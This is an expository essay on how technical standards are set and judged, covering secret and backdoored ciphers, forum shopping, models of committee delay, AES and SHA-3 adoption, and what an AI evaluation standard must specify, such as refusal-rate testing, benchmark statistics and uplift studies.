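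| Design | Could outsiders read it? | Dates from | First published analysis of the weakness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | Yes, NIST's text was free online | 2006 | 2007 | About a year |
| GEA-1 | No | 1998 | 2021 | 23 years |
| TEA1 | No | Mid-1990s | 2023 | More than 25 years |

Three cases are too few to establish a rate, and the table omits secret ciphers whose flaws haven't been discovered. But once researchers had the ETSI designs, the analysis took a small team a few years at most, so the main obstacle had been lack of access.

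Export control may well be the real reason the cipher was weak, and it is a better excuse than sabotage. In the 1990s, a committee that wanted to sell equipment abroad had to bargain with governments over the strength of its ciphers. But secrecy misled buyers about the cipher's strength. If ETSI had told them they were getting 40 bits or 32, they might have accepted the weak cipher anyway, and a railway could have added its own encryption.

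### Refused by one committee, published by another

The NSA had an easier time with Dual EC at ISO than at NIST. In 2003 the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security, SC 27, had its own draft standard for random-number generators, without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries voting approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft, which contained Dual EC. ISO's 2005 standard included Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues call this a "blunt takeover". Some delegates may simply have found the American text more complete, but a sponsor willing to write a full replacement has an advantage over members who send in corrections.

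The same subcommittee was much less accommodating a decade later, when the NSA proposed Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices such as sensors. Delegates, including experts from Germany, Israel and Belgium, asked how the agency had arrived at the designs and were unhappy with the answers. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions in 2017, and SC 27 dropped the rest in 2018.

The delegates rejected the two ciphers because of the NSA's record and its incomplete explanations, though nobody had broken either one. The rejection may have hurt users, since Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt cheap Android phones before it developed Adiantum. But a committee can't wait for proof of a back door, because the designer would take care to hide it. It can reasonably demand a full design rationale instead, which an honest designer can usually supply.

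Despite the refusal, another ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 31, published both Simon and Speck in 2018 in its standards for the radio tags that track goods. A buyer who sees "ISO/IEC" on one of these specifications is unlikely to know that their own security specialists had rejected the cipher in it.

Something similar happened to TLS. In 2017 and 2018, IETF participants proposed ways for banks to keep decrypting their own traffic under TLS 1.3, but the working group adopted none of them. In October 2018, ETSI published its own variant of the protocol that allows this decryption. In ordinary TLS 1.3, the server makes a new key for each connection and then discards it. In ETSI's variant, the server reuses one key and shares it with monitoring equipment, so anyone who steals that key can read all the traffic it protected. Ordinary browsers connect as usual, so their users are unlikely to notice.

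ETSI's specification openly describes the shared key, and a bank may have good reasons to inspect traffic inside its own data centre. The problem was largely the name "eTLS", which made the protocol sound like a kind of TLS. ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF complained. With forum shopping, then, reviewers need to make sure that an objection raised at one body reaches the people who vote at the next, though they may not need to find anything hidden.

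### Wording that anything satisfies

Vague wording is harder to expose than a bad constant, because there is no hidden number to find. If a standard says that a developer "shall take appropriate measures" against deceptive outputs, a critic can't demonstrate a flaw in that wording the way Shumow and Ferguson did in Dual EC. The committee can reply that it left the wording flexible on purpose, and for some subjects this is a fair answer.

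A committee could still test its draft before publishing it. It could describe an imaginary company that does almost nothing about safety, give the description and the draft to several auditors who don't confer, and ask each whether the company complies. The draft is too weak if the company passes, and ambiguous if the auditors disagree. The committee doesn't need a theory of what the right threshold would be to run this test, which is much like the IETF's practice of having two teams write programs from the same specification.

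### How many reviewers are enough

For flaws that a reader can find, a simple formula shows what extra reviewers add. If each of *n* reviewers independently finds a given flaw with probability *p*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each reviewer independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of catching a flaw, three reviewers have a 27% chance of catching it, twenty have an 88% chance, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. Nobody knows *p* for a real flaw, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the chance rises as reviewers are added. They also depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch flaws independently.

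If the twenty reviewers work for four employers, and colleagues read the draft together and agree on a joint view, there are effectively only four reviewers, and the chance falls to 34%. Colleagues may also share a reason to keep quiet. Microsoft partners joined Sweden's committee just before the vote on Office Open XML, and they added much less scrutiny than their numbers would suggest.

Shared methods can matter even more. Suppose all twenty reviewers know the same techniques, which give each of them a 20% chance of finding any given flaw in one half of the flaws and no chance of finding any in the other half. Each reviewer still catches one flaw in ten on average, but together the twenty catch only 49%, and adding reviewers with the same training will never get them past 50%. A group of three loses less, catching 24% instead of 27%. So the larger a committee is, the more it gains from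 recruiting someone with a different background.

SIKE, a post-quantum scheme, survived years of review for roughly this reason before it was broken using a theorem from an unfamiliar part of geometry. An AI model can also supply a different method, as one did with HAWK. But twenty copies of one model provide much less independent review than twenty separate reviewers, though somewhat more than a single reviewer, since copies can disagree, as they did in that case.

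The formula also leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw, which is where the process failed with Dual EC. Certicom's staff found the flaw and apparently told nobody on the committee, and Ferguson reported it but didn't get it removed. If only half of those who find a flaw report it, the chance that at least one of twenty reviewers reports it drops from 88% to 64%. If the standards body then acts on half of the flaws it hears about, the chance of a repair is 32%. A standards body may gain more by publishing its answers to objections than by inviting another ten people to comment.

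### The findings held back in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

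In July Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and on a shortened version of AES, neither of which affected a system in use. The latest case involves cryptography that people depend on, and the government wants a say in further research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

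#### The case for restricting access

Publishing an attack helps attackers immediately, while defenders may need years to replace the cryptography in bank cards, web servers and cars. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. Users can protect themselves without knowing how an attack works, because replacements based on different mathematics already exist.

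VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and finish it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide who sees such research and when.

Talking about a finding early can also do harm. In late November, rumours spread that AI had broken encryption, after Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a separate set of results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic published those results on 30 November, and a new panel of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found no practical break. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, concludes that in some cases "responsible communication means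 waiting to communicate". That is a good argument for a delay of days or weeks that ends with publication and an independent assessment, but a much weaker one for indefinite secrecy.

#### The case against

Because no algorithm has been named, people have had to guess. Soghoian (2026) collects some of the guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The chief executive of Cloudflare advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic-curve methods, the two main kinds of cryptography used in web encryption, are affected. Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a very widely used elliptic curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. A former NSA official urged everyone to stay calm. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline.

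Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the announcement's reassuring claims, such as that the new standards are safe. If the rumour about P-256 is right, outsiders will want to know whether the weakness affects all curves of that size or only P-256, whose constants came from the NSA. The companies' remark that the weaknesses "have always existed" is consistent with both.

Who gets the first look also matters. The NSA is supposed to protect American communications and to break other people's, and a weakness that only it and a few companies know about is useful for the second job. In the Dual EC affair, NIST deferred to the agency on this kind of question. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the new weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can say. A clearance requirement would also leave fewer reviewers, with similar employers and training, and the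 review formula suggests that both changes would make review worse.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of attacks on deployed systems but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories can make the same discoveries. The NSA's proposals do not distinguish between these two measures. Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry figures and independent experts have also objected that research controls would damage national security. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at public code-breaking, since the world is choosing new algorithms now and can still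 change its choices (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The case for withholding the attack itself is strong while so many systems remain exposed. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker, since the government has already told everyone to migrate and the names would help an organisation with a thousand systems decide which to fix first. Published guesses have already given attackers much of the hint that naming the algorithms would provide about where to look. The case for restricting research is weaker still, unless the NSA can show that leading laboratories abroad are well behind.

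One option between publication and secrecy is to let a few independent experts examine the attack in confidence, with the right to publish their judgement of how serious it is and a fixed date for releasing the rest. The lattice results were handled roughly this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a date for releasing the December findings.

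## Delay and adoption: models and measurements

Extra reviewers, written answers to objections and repeat ballots make it harder to pass a weakened specification, but they also take time. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites the IEC's annual report, which gave a mean development time of 87 months for 1991. Committees spent some of that time checking the text, but Farrell and Simcoe study the time a committee loses when two sponsors each want their own design and neither will give way.

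### Waiting for the other side to concede

Rival sponsors could settle with a payment, but standards bodies discourage this, partly because competition authorities might object. When the two designs can't be merged either, each sponsor argues for its own or holds out until one concedes, which economists call a war of attrition.

The simplest version has two identical sponsors who know everything about each other. Winning instead of losing is worth *V* to each, and every month of delay costs each of them *c*. Neither can follow a predictable plan, because a sponsor that was sure to give up in June would face a rival happy to wait until July. In equilibrium each concedes at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If the rival concedes at a rate of *h* a month, a short extra wait gains *hV* a month on average and costs *c*, so *h*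 = *c*/*V*. Either sponsor can end the contest, so it ends at twice that rate, and the expected delay is

*V*/(2*c*)

With *V* at $24 million and *c* at $1 million, the expected delay is 12 months. Halving *V* cuts it to six. Delays vary widely around the average, and a contest expected to last 12 months has a 14% chance of lasting more than two years.

In those 12 months the two sponsors spend $24 million between them, the full value of winning. Each spends an average of $12 million for an even chance of winning, so neither can expect to do better than if it had conceded on the first day. A coin toss at the start would have produced an equally good standard at no cost. Cheaper meetings don't reduce total spending, because halving *c* doubles the delay.

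### When waiting picks the better design

A coin toss is less attractive if one design is better than the other. In Farrell and Simcoe's fuller model, each sponsor privately knows the quality of its own proposal. Both sponsors gain from a better standard, but the winner gets a larger share. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest, *v*, by how much larger that share is, so *v* = 0.5 means the winner gets 50% more than the loser.

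A sponsor with a better proposal gains more by winning, so it holds out longer. The sponsor with the worse proposal therefore gives up first, and the committee adopts the better one. Holding out delays the decision, and the delay grows in proportion to *v*.

Suppose, in their formula, that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, *v* is 0.5, and both sponsors discount the future at 10% a year. The sponsor of the weaker proposal then concedes in under six months if that proposal scores 30, but holds out for more than eight years if it scores 90. The longest delays therefore come when the choice matters least, since the rival to a proposal that scores 90 can be at most ten points better.

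A neutral participant who can't judge the designs can improve on this by letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random. In the example, the best time to choose is after about 17 months. By then every sponsor with a score below 50 has conceded, and if both sponsors are still holding out, the harm from further delay would outweigh the likely benefit. With stronger vested interests the neutral participant should step in sooner, after about 14 months if *v* is 1. This participant could be a committee member with a casting vote and no stake in either design, or a government agency that will decide by a fixed date unless the industry agrees first. An agency deadline is one remedy for a committee that runs late, as the one writing standards for the EU AI Act has.

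The other remedy is to reduce *v*, for example with rules that limit what a winner can charge for its patents. This shortens the delay without making the selection worse. It can also give sponsors more reason to improve their designs, because a long delay also reduces the winner's reward.

It is optimistic to treat patience as a sign of quality, as the model does. A large company may hold out longer because it needs the standard less than a small one does, and Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that waiting may then favour large companies' proposals. The evidence on what committees select is mixed. Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) cite a 1990 study by Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu that found a bias towards technologies backed by large firms, though large firms may also produce better technology. They also cite work on four major standards bodies which found that patents included in standards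 were already cited more than average before anyone disclosed them.

A more important assumption for safety standards is that both sponsors in the model prefer either standard to none, so delay hurts them both. A company that would have to pay for an expensive test may prefer no standard. Delay then doesn't hurt it, so it has no reason to concede. Lowering the stakes in the choice between rival designs won't persuade such a company to concede, but a deadline or a vote that can override it might.

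### Commercial stakes and delay at the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; final version published 2012) tested whether higher stakes slow a committee down. Simcoe used the IETF's public archives from 1993 to 2003, when the internet went from an academic network to a large business. He measured the time from first version to last for each draft in his main sample, which contains 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups.

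He had no direct measure of what participants stood to gain, so he took the organisations that had posted to a working group's mailing list in the previous year and calculated what share had commercial internet addresses, mostly those ending in .com or .net. He called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Commercial groups might take longer than academic ones just because they have harder problems or slower chairs, so Simcoe used the IETF's Informational and Experimental RFCs as a control. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but they aren't standards, so companies have less reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slows standards but not these other documents, conflict over the standard is the likely cause.

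That is roughly what he found. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control documents. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months for a typical standard. The effect was largest for standards closest to the applications people use, where companies had products to protect, and small or absent for the older, underlying routing protocols.

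The estimate ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point across Simcoe's main models. Authors who meet fierce opposition can give up on a standard and publish an Informational RFC instead, which would put some of the most disputed drafts in the control group. The largest estimate came from a model in which Simcoe allowed for this by counting words such as "MUST" and "SHALL" in the first draft, since authors use them in documents they intend as standards.

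Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, again relative to the control documents. Simcoe attributes this to university researchers having little to trade when they work on only one or two standards, whereas a large company can give way in one committee in return for support in another. This result is less robust, because the difference fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant when he compared only documents from the same working group.

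The average total time rose from 490 days for standards first submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those from 2001, then fell to 703 days for those from 2003. Some of the added time may have been useful. In earlier versions of the paper, Simcoe found that other documents cited the slower standards more often, a pattern missing from the control group. The arguments may have improved the text, or important standards may attract both arguments and citations.

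### Choosing who will judge

A sponsor facing a long dispute in one committee can take its proposal to another. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, treat a standards body as a certifier whose endorsement gives users information they can't easily get themselves. Bodies differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests. A body that gives them less weight is more likely to refuse, but its approval persuades more people.

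An example shows how the sponsor chooses a body to endorse its proposal. Suppose users know that the proposal starts four points short of what they would accept, and that its hidden quality is equally likely to add anything from −10 to +10 points. A body that cares only about users will endorse the proposal if its hidden quality is at least +4, which happens 30% of the time. A friendlier body, willing to overlook a shortfall of six points for the sponsor's sake, will endorse it if its hidden quality is at least −2, which happens 60% of the time. The proposals this body endorses have an average hidden quality of +4, just enough to persuade users. Users would ignore an endorsement from any friendlier body, so the sponsor chooses this one.

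So the sponsor picks the friendliest body that users still believe. If its proposal had started only two points short, the sponsor could have chosen a body willing to overlook eight points and won approval 80% of the time. Sponsors of weaker proposals have to choose tougher bodies or make concessions such as free patent licences.

In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) looked for these patterns in the rules of nearly 60 bodies, most of them in computing and telecommunications. They scored each body from zero to four for friendliness to sponsors, giving one point each for being a special-interest group, admitting only corporate members, deciding by simple majority and being founded after 1995. They then scored the concessions each body demanded, such as patent licensing on set terms and binding dispute resolution. As the model predicts, friendlier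 bodies demanded less, with a correlation of −0.53.

The evidence that better standards go to friendlier bodies is much weaker. Chiao and colleagues couldn't measure the quality of a standard, so they used the maturity of its technical field. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). They also compared rulebooks and did not observe sponsors choosing between bodies. Fu, Tan and Wang (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Technology Choices in Standard Setting*, found that more firms declare essential patents in a standard when the body's policies favour technology developers. That is consistent with sponsors choosing friendlier bodies, but friendly policies may also encourage firms already at the body to declare more patents.

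Wiegmann, Eggers and colleagues (2022), in *Competing Standard-Setting Organizations*, complain that this line of work simplifies standards bodies so much that practitioners might not recognise them. Their choice experiment for 141 standards professionals includes factors that the earlier work left out. For instance, a company may join a body because it already knows the other members, or avoid a broad one because it would have less influence there.

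The forum-shopping model is reassuring only if users can tell a tough standards body from a friendly one and are free to reject a standard. Few buyers could have told the difference in the case of the Simon and Speck ciphers, which one ISO/IEC subcommittee refused and another published. If a law rewards companies for following a standard, the sponsor no longer needs to persuade users and loses its main reason to choose a tough body.

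### How much AES was worth

In a study commissioned by NIST, *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) asked companies and public bodies what they would have had to spend if NIST had never run the AES programme. The costs included slower processing, incompatible systems, security breaches and time spent testing rival products. In this scenario, at least five ciphers would have competed until about 2005, when the market would have settled on something like Camellia, a Japanese cipher similar to AES.

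| Basis of the estimate | Net benefit | Benefit per dollar NIST spent |
|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents who reported benefits in figures | $0.84 billion, valued in 1996 | $29 |
| All 169 respondents, by extrapolation | $8.8 billion, valued in 2017 | $70 |
| Whole sectors of the US economy, by extrapolation | $250 billion, valued in 2017 | $1,976 |

NIST's announcement gave the last ratio, 1,976 to 1, and its director called the programme an "outstanding return on investment". But that figure is the weakest of the three, because Leech and colleagues extended the results to every sector with at least ten respondents, including agriculture, construction and the arts. They had reached many of those respondents through security and standards associations, so a farm that answered the survey probably cared more about encryption than most farms do. Even the smallest figure depends on people's guesses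 about what would have happened without the programme.

Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, doubts that the benefits of AES run to billions of dollars, because cryptographers would have developed other replacements for the old cipher and people would have used them. The cipher Camellia supports his argument, since its designers published it in 2000, the year NIST chose Rijndael as the AES. However, some American experts told Leech and colleagues that Camellia would not have existed without the AES contest. Schneier does agree that a common cipher everyone trusts is worth far more than it cost.

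The estimate compares AES with several years of confusion, and most of the savings come from everyone using the same adequate cipher. If NIST had picked Serpent or Twofish, the survey would probably have produced similarly enormous numbers, so the estimate is little evidence of how well the contest chose.

### Why SHA-3 spread slowly

SHA-3 also came from an open contest, but its early adoption was much slower. When the IETF published TLS 1.3 in 2018, three years after the SHA-3 standard, all the protocol's cipher suites used the older SHA-2 family of hash functions.

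SHA-3 has been adopted less widely than AES mainly because SHA-2 remained secure. AES replaced DES, which people could already break, whereas SHA-3 was meant to guard against an attack on SHA-2 that has not emerged, and NIST still approves SHA-2. Leech and colleagues also estimate that AES is about six times as fast as triple DES, the stopgap it replaced. SHA-3 gave most users no such gain. It usually runs slower than SHA-2 in software, partly because NIST kept large capacities, and many processors have special instructions for SHA-2.

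SHA-3 is now spreading through two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use its functions internally. A company that installs either one starts using SHA-3 even if it never compared hash functions. SHA-3's slow start and recent growth are both weak evidence about the quality of its design.

### Chosen and compelled adoption

AES also spread partly by choice and partly by compulsion. US federal agencies have to use approved cryptography to protect sensitive data, so companies that sell to them need to support it. Other standards bodies then included AES in their own specifications, such as those for digital cinema and driving licences, so anyone who followed those used AES too. Camellia had approval from ISO and from European and Japanese evaluation projects, yet few people in the United States used it. The two ciphers are technically similar, so quality can't explain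 such a large difference in use.

Old standards also survive because replacing them is expensive. Leech and colleagues found that high switching costs had delayed the move to AES, and that few organisations had felt they needed anything stronger than triple DES. In 1995, DES would have looked like an excellent standard if judged by its number of users, even though its key was short.

Voluntary adoption is evidence of where a standard works well. Google used AES on phones that could run it quickly and developed Adiantum for those that couldn't. Uptake that stops where a legal requirement ends shows only that companies obey the requirement. Sometimes it doesn't even show that anyone uses the standard. For example, the government-validated version of OpenSSL included Dual EC, but its implementation never worked.

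## What an AI evaluation standard has to specify

Wide use is weak evidence that a standard is good, so anyone judging an AI evaluation standard has to read the text. A useful test is whether two competent laboratories could both follow it and still reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

### Two laboratories and one chatbot

Suppose a standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a representative set of harmful requests, and two laboratories agree on the same 200 requests. The first laboratory sends each request once. The chatbot refuses 196 of them, or 98%, so it passes.

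The second laboratory's staff send each request ten times, because people often try again after a refusal. They count a request as refused only if the chatbot refuses every time. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting help, the chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chatbot fails.

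Neither laboratory has made a mistake, because the standard doesn't say how many times to make each request. Making a request once doesn't show whether repeating it would change the refusal rate. If the chatbot always helps with the same four requests and never with the others, the second laboratory will also find a refusal rate of 98%.

The laboratories could disagree for other reasons. One might test the chatbot as customers get it, with filters that block some answers, while the other tests the underlying model. One might count a reply as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though the rest gives half the instructions.

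### What a complete text fixes

In early 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft divides the work into three stages, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A standard would have to settle at least eight matters within those stages to keep two laboratories from disagreeing.

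| Matter | What the text has to settle | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Property claimed | What a good result is supposed to show | "Safe" means polite to one tester and hard to misuse to another |
| Tasks | Where the test cases come from and what they represent | Testers use only English for a product sold in twenty countries |
| Effort | How many attempts, how much time and skill, and whether testers may retrain the model | One laboratory asks once and another asks ten times |
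| Version and tools | The exact model, settings, filters and connected software | Testers switch off the web access that customers have |
| Scoring | Who or what grades the answers, and how to treat partial ones | An apology followed by instructions counts as a refusal |
| Statistics | Sample size, independence and uncertainty | 98% of 50 cases looks as solid as 98% of 5,000 |
| Reporting | Which results to publish, including abandoned runs | A company reports the best of several attempts |
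| Pass mark | The threshold, if there is one, and the reason for it | Each company picks a level it already meets |

Effort matters most when testers want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, because the model looks harmless if they give up early. A company testing its own product has little reason to persist, whereas the cryptographers who attacked AES candidates could build their reputations by breaking one. A standard can set a minimum number of hours and attempts. It can also require testers to show that their method detects the ability in a model known to have it, much as a medical laboratory runs its test on a known positive sample.

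Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say a licensed outside evaluator should record details including the version, the connected tools, the permitted uses, the people affected and whatever the evaluator left out. A finding would apply only within those limits, so a company couldn't use a test of one version to vouch for the next version or for its brand as a whole.

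Fitting a test to its setting can make its results harder to compare with others. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital will probably learn more from a test built around its own patients. But if every hospital builds its own, none of them can use the results to compare two products.

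### Whether the test measures the property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app could score about as well by telling everyone they don't have it.

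Accuracy can be misleading. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people, 200 have melanoma. An app that always answers "no" is right 99.8% of the time but finds none of them. Another app finds 180 of the 200 but also raises a false alarm for 2% of the healthy people. The second app is more useful, yet its accuracy is only about 98%, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, although hardly any patient would consider them equally bad.

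For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Some also measured two things at once. For example, a model might solve a logic puzzle but lose the mark for giving the answer in the wrong format.

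A benchmark that scores low on construct validity can still be useful to researchers, who may only want to know whether this month's model beats last month's. Low validity is a bigger problem in a standard, because a regulator or buyer will assume the benchmark measures the property it names.

### Statistics

#### Zero failures in 300 trials

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 independent harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

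(1 − *p*)^300

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. So after a test with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A product that receives a million such requests a day could fail nearly 10,000 times daily. The tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are ten requests, each worded 30 ways, and the wording makes no difference to the chatbot, the tester has only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. The result applies only to cases like those in the sample, so 300 blunt requests in English don't show how the chatbot would respond to a patient attacker or to someone writing in Hindi.

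#### What NIST AI 800-3 asks for

In February 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that a single percentage can be an estimate of either of two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST asks evaluators to say which of the two they are estimating, choose a method that suits it and disclose their assumptions.

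Generalised accuracy is less certain than benchmark accuracy because the test questions are only a sample. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions and one of three benchmarks in NIST's study, has 198 questions. If a model answers each question once and gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error for its generalised accuracy is about 5.6 percentage points either way. NIST tested 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A safety standard will nearly always need generalised accuracy, because real users will ask questions that aren't in the test.

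NIST also recommends a technique that is common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability *a* and each question an easiness *b*, and assumes that the chance *p* of a correct answer follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*

The technique estimates all these values together. It often gives narrower margins of error than simple averages, but only if the extra assumptions hold, so evaluators have to check them. It can also reveal odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

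The same technique separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, which an average score does not distinguish. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. They did consistently well on some of the table questions and badly on others, while on the fallacies task they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In the chatbot example, whether the chatbot passes at the second laboratory depends on whether it always helps with the same four requests or occasionally helps with any of the 200.

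### Testing people instead of models

Some safety questions are about what people can do with AI, such as whether a chatbot would help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. Researchers answer them with uplift studies, which usually assign people at random to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft on such studies, SP 2400-801, and it is accepting public comments on the proposed practices until 22 February 2027. NIST's announcement is titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

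Researchers outside government have also proposed rules. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) borrow four tests of validity from the social sciences. The evaluator has to show that the difference between the trial's groups is more than chance, that the AI caused it, that the task measures the ability in question, and that the result would hold for other people and settings. They add a fifth principle, that the study must be transparent enough for others to repeat and verify it.

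Showing that a result would hold for people outside the study has become harder. In August 2025, the evaluation group METR began studying how much AI speeds up software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the estimated speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

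METR's next design compared two AI models, with no group working without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of people who refuse to work without AI, but it measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one, on a single task. A standard for uplift studies therefore has to specify the comparison, or two evaluators could use "uplift" to mean different things.

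Results also go out of date quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined transcripts from a 2025 study in which AI had not made novices better at biology. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, which adds to the usual explanation that laboratory work depends on practical know-how a chatbot can't pass on. In one case, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model got both right. A regulator who still relied on the original finding would be relying on a weakness that newer models may not have.

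### Who sets the pass mark

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to also leave the number to companies, because scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates and standards committees tend to avoid hard value judgements. A company could then follow the standard and still choose a lenient threshold.

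Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that a standard should state an acceptable level of risk and compare it with real-world alternatives, not with zero risk. This is sensible, but the acceptable level must still depend on how the AI is used. The alternative to a melanoma app could be a dermatologist, a hurried family doctor or no examination at all. An app that would be dangerous as a replacement for the dermatologist might save lives where there is no doctor.

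### Why AI tests are unlike ciphers

Cryptographers agree fairly well on what counts as breaking a cipher, but there is no such agreement on what counts as breaking a chatbot's safeguards. If a chatbot gives one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts, a critic can call the safeguard broken, and the developer can reply that the error is rare and the information was already available in a library. A standard can settle this by defining a broken safeguard, for example as one that lets testers get complete, working instructions within 100 attempts, as judged independently by two experts. People may still think this definition too strict or too lax, but they will agree on what is being measured.

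Publishing AES also doesn't weaken it, because an attacker who reads the standard still needs the key. But developers train AI models on huge amounts of text from the web, so once a test is online, a model may learn the answers instead of the skill being tested. Some test writers add a unique string of characters to their files so that developers can filter them out, but this works only if developers do the filtering. It is safer to keep the questions private, as MLCommons does with part of its AILuminate benchmark. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST is taking the same approach by grading models on data that only the platform has.

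Some questions would have to stay private anyway. A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may include the correct answers, which would be useful to someone building one. But outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see, as with ETSI's secret ciphers. A standards body could let a few independent experts inspect the questions, and it could publish the harmless ones when it retires them. It could also publish a hash of the full set in advance, so anyone who later gets access can confirm nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

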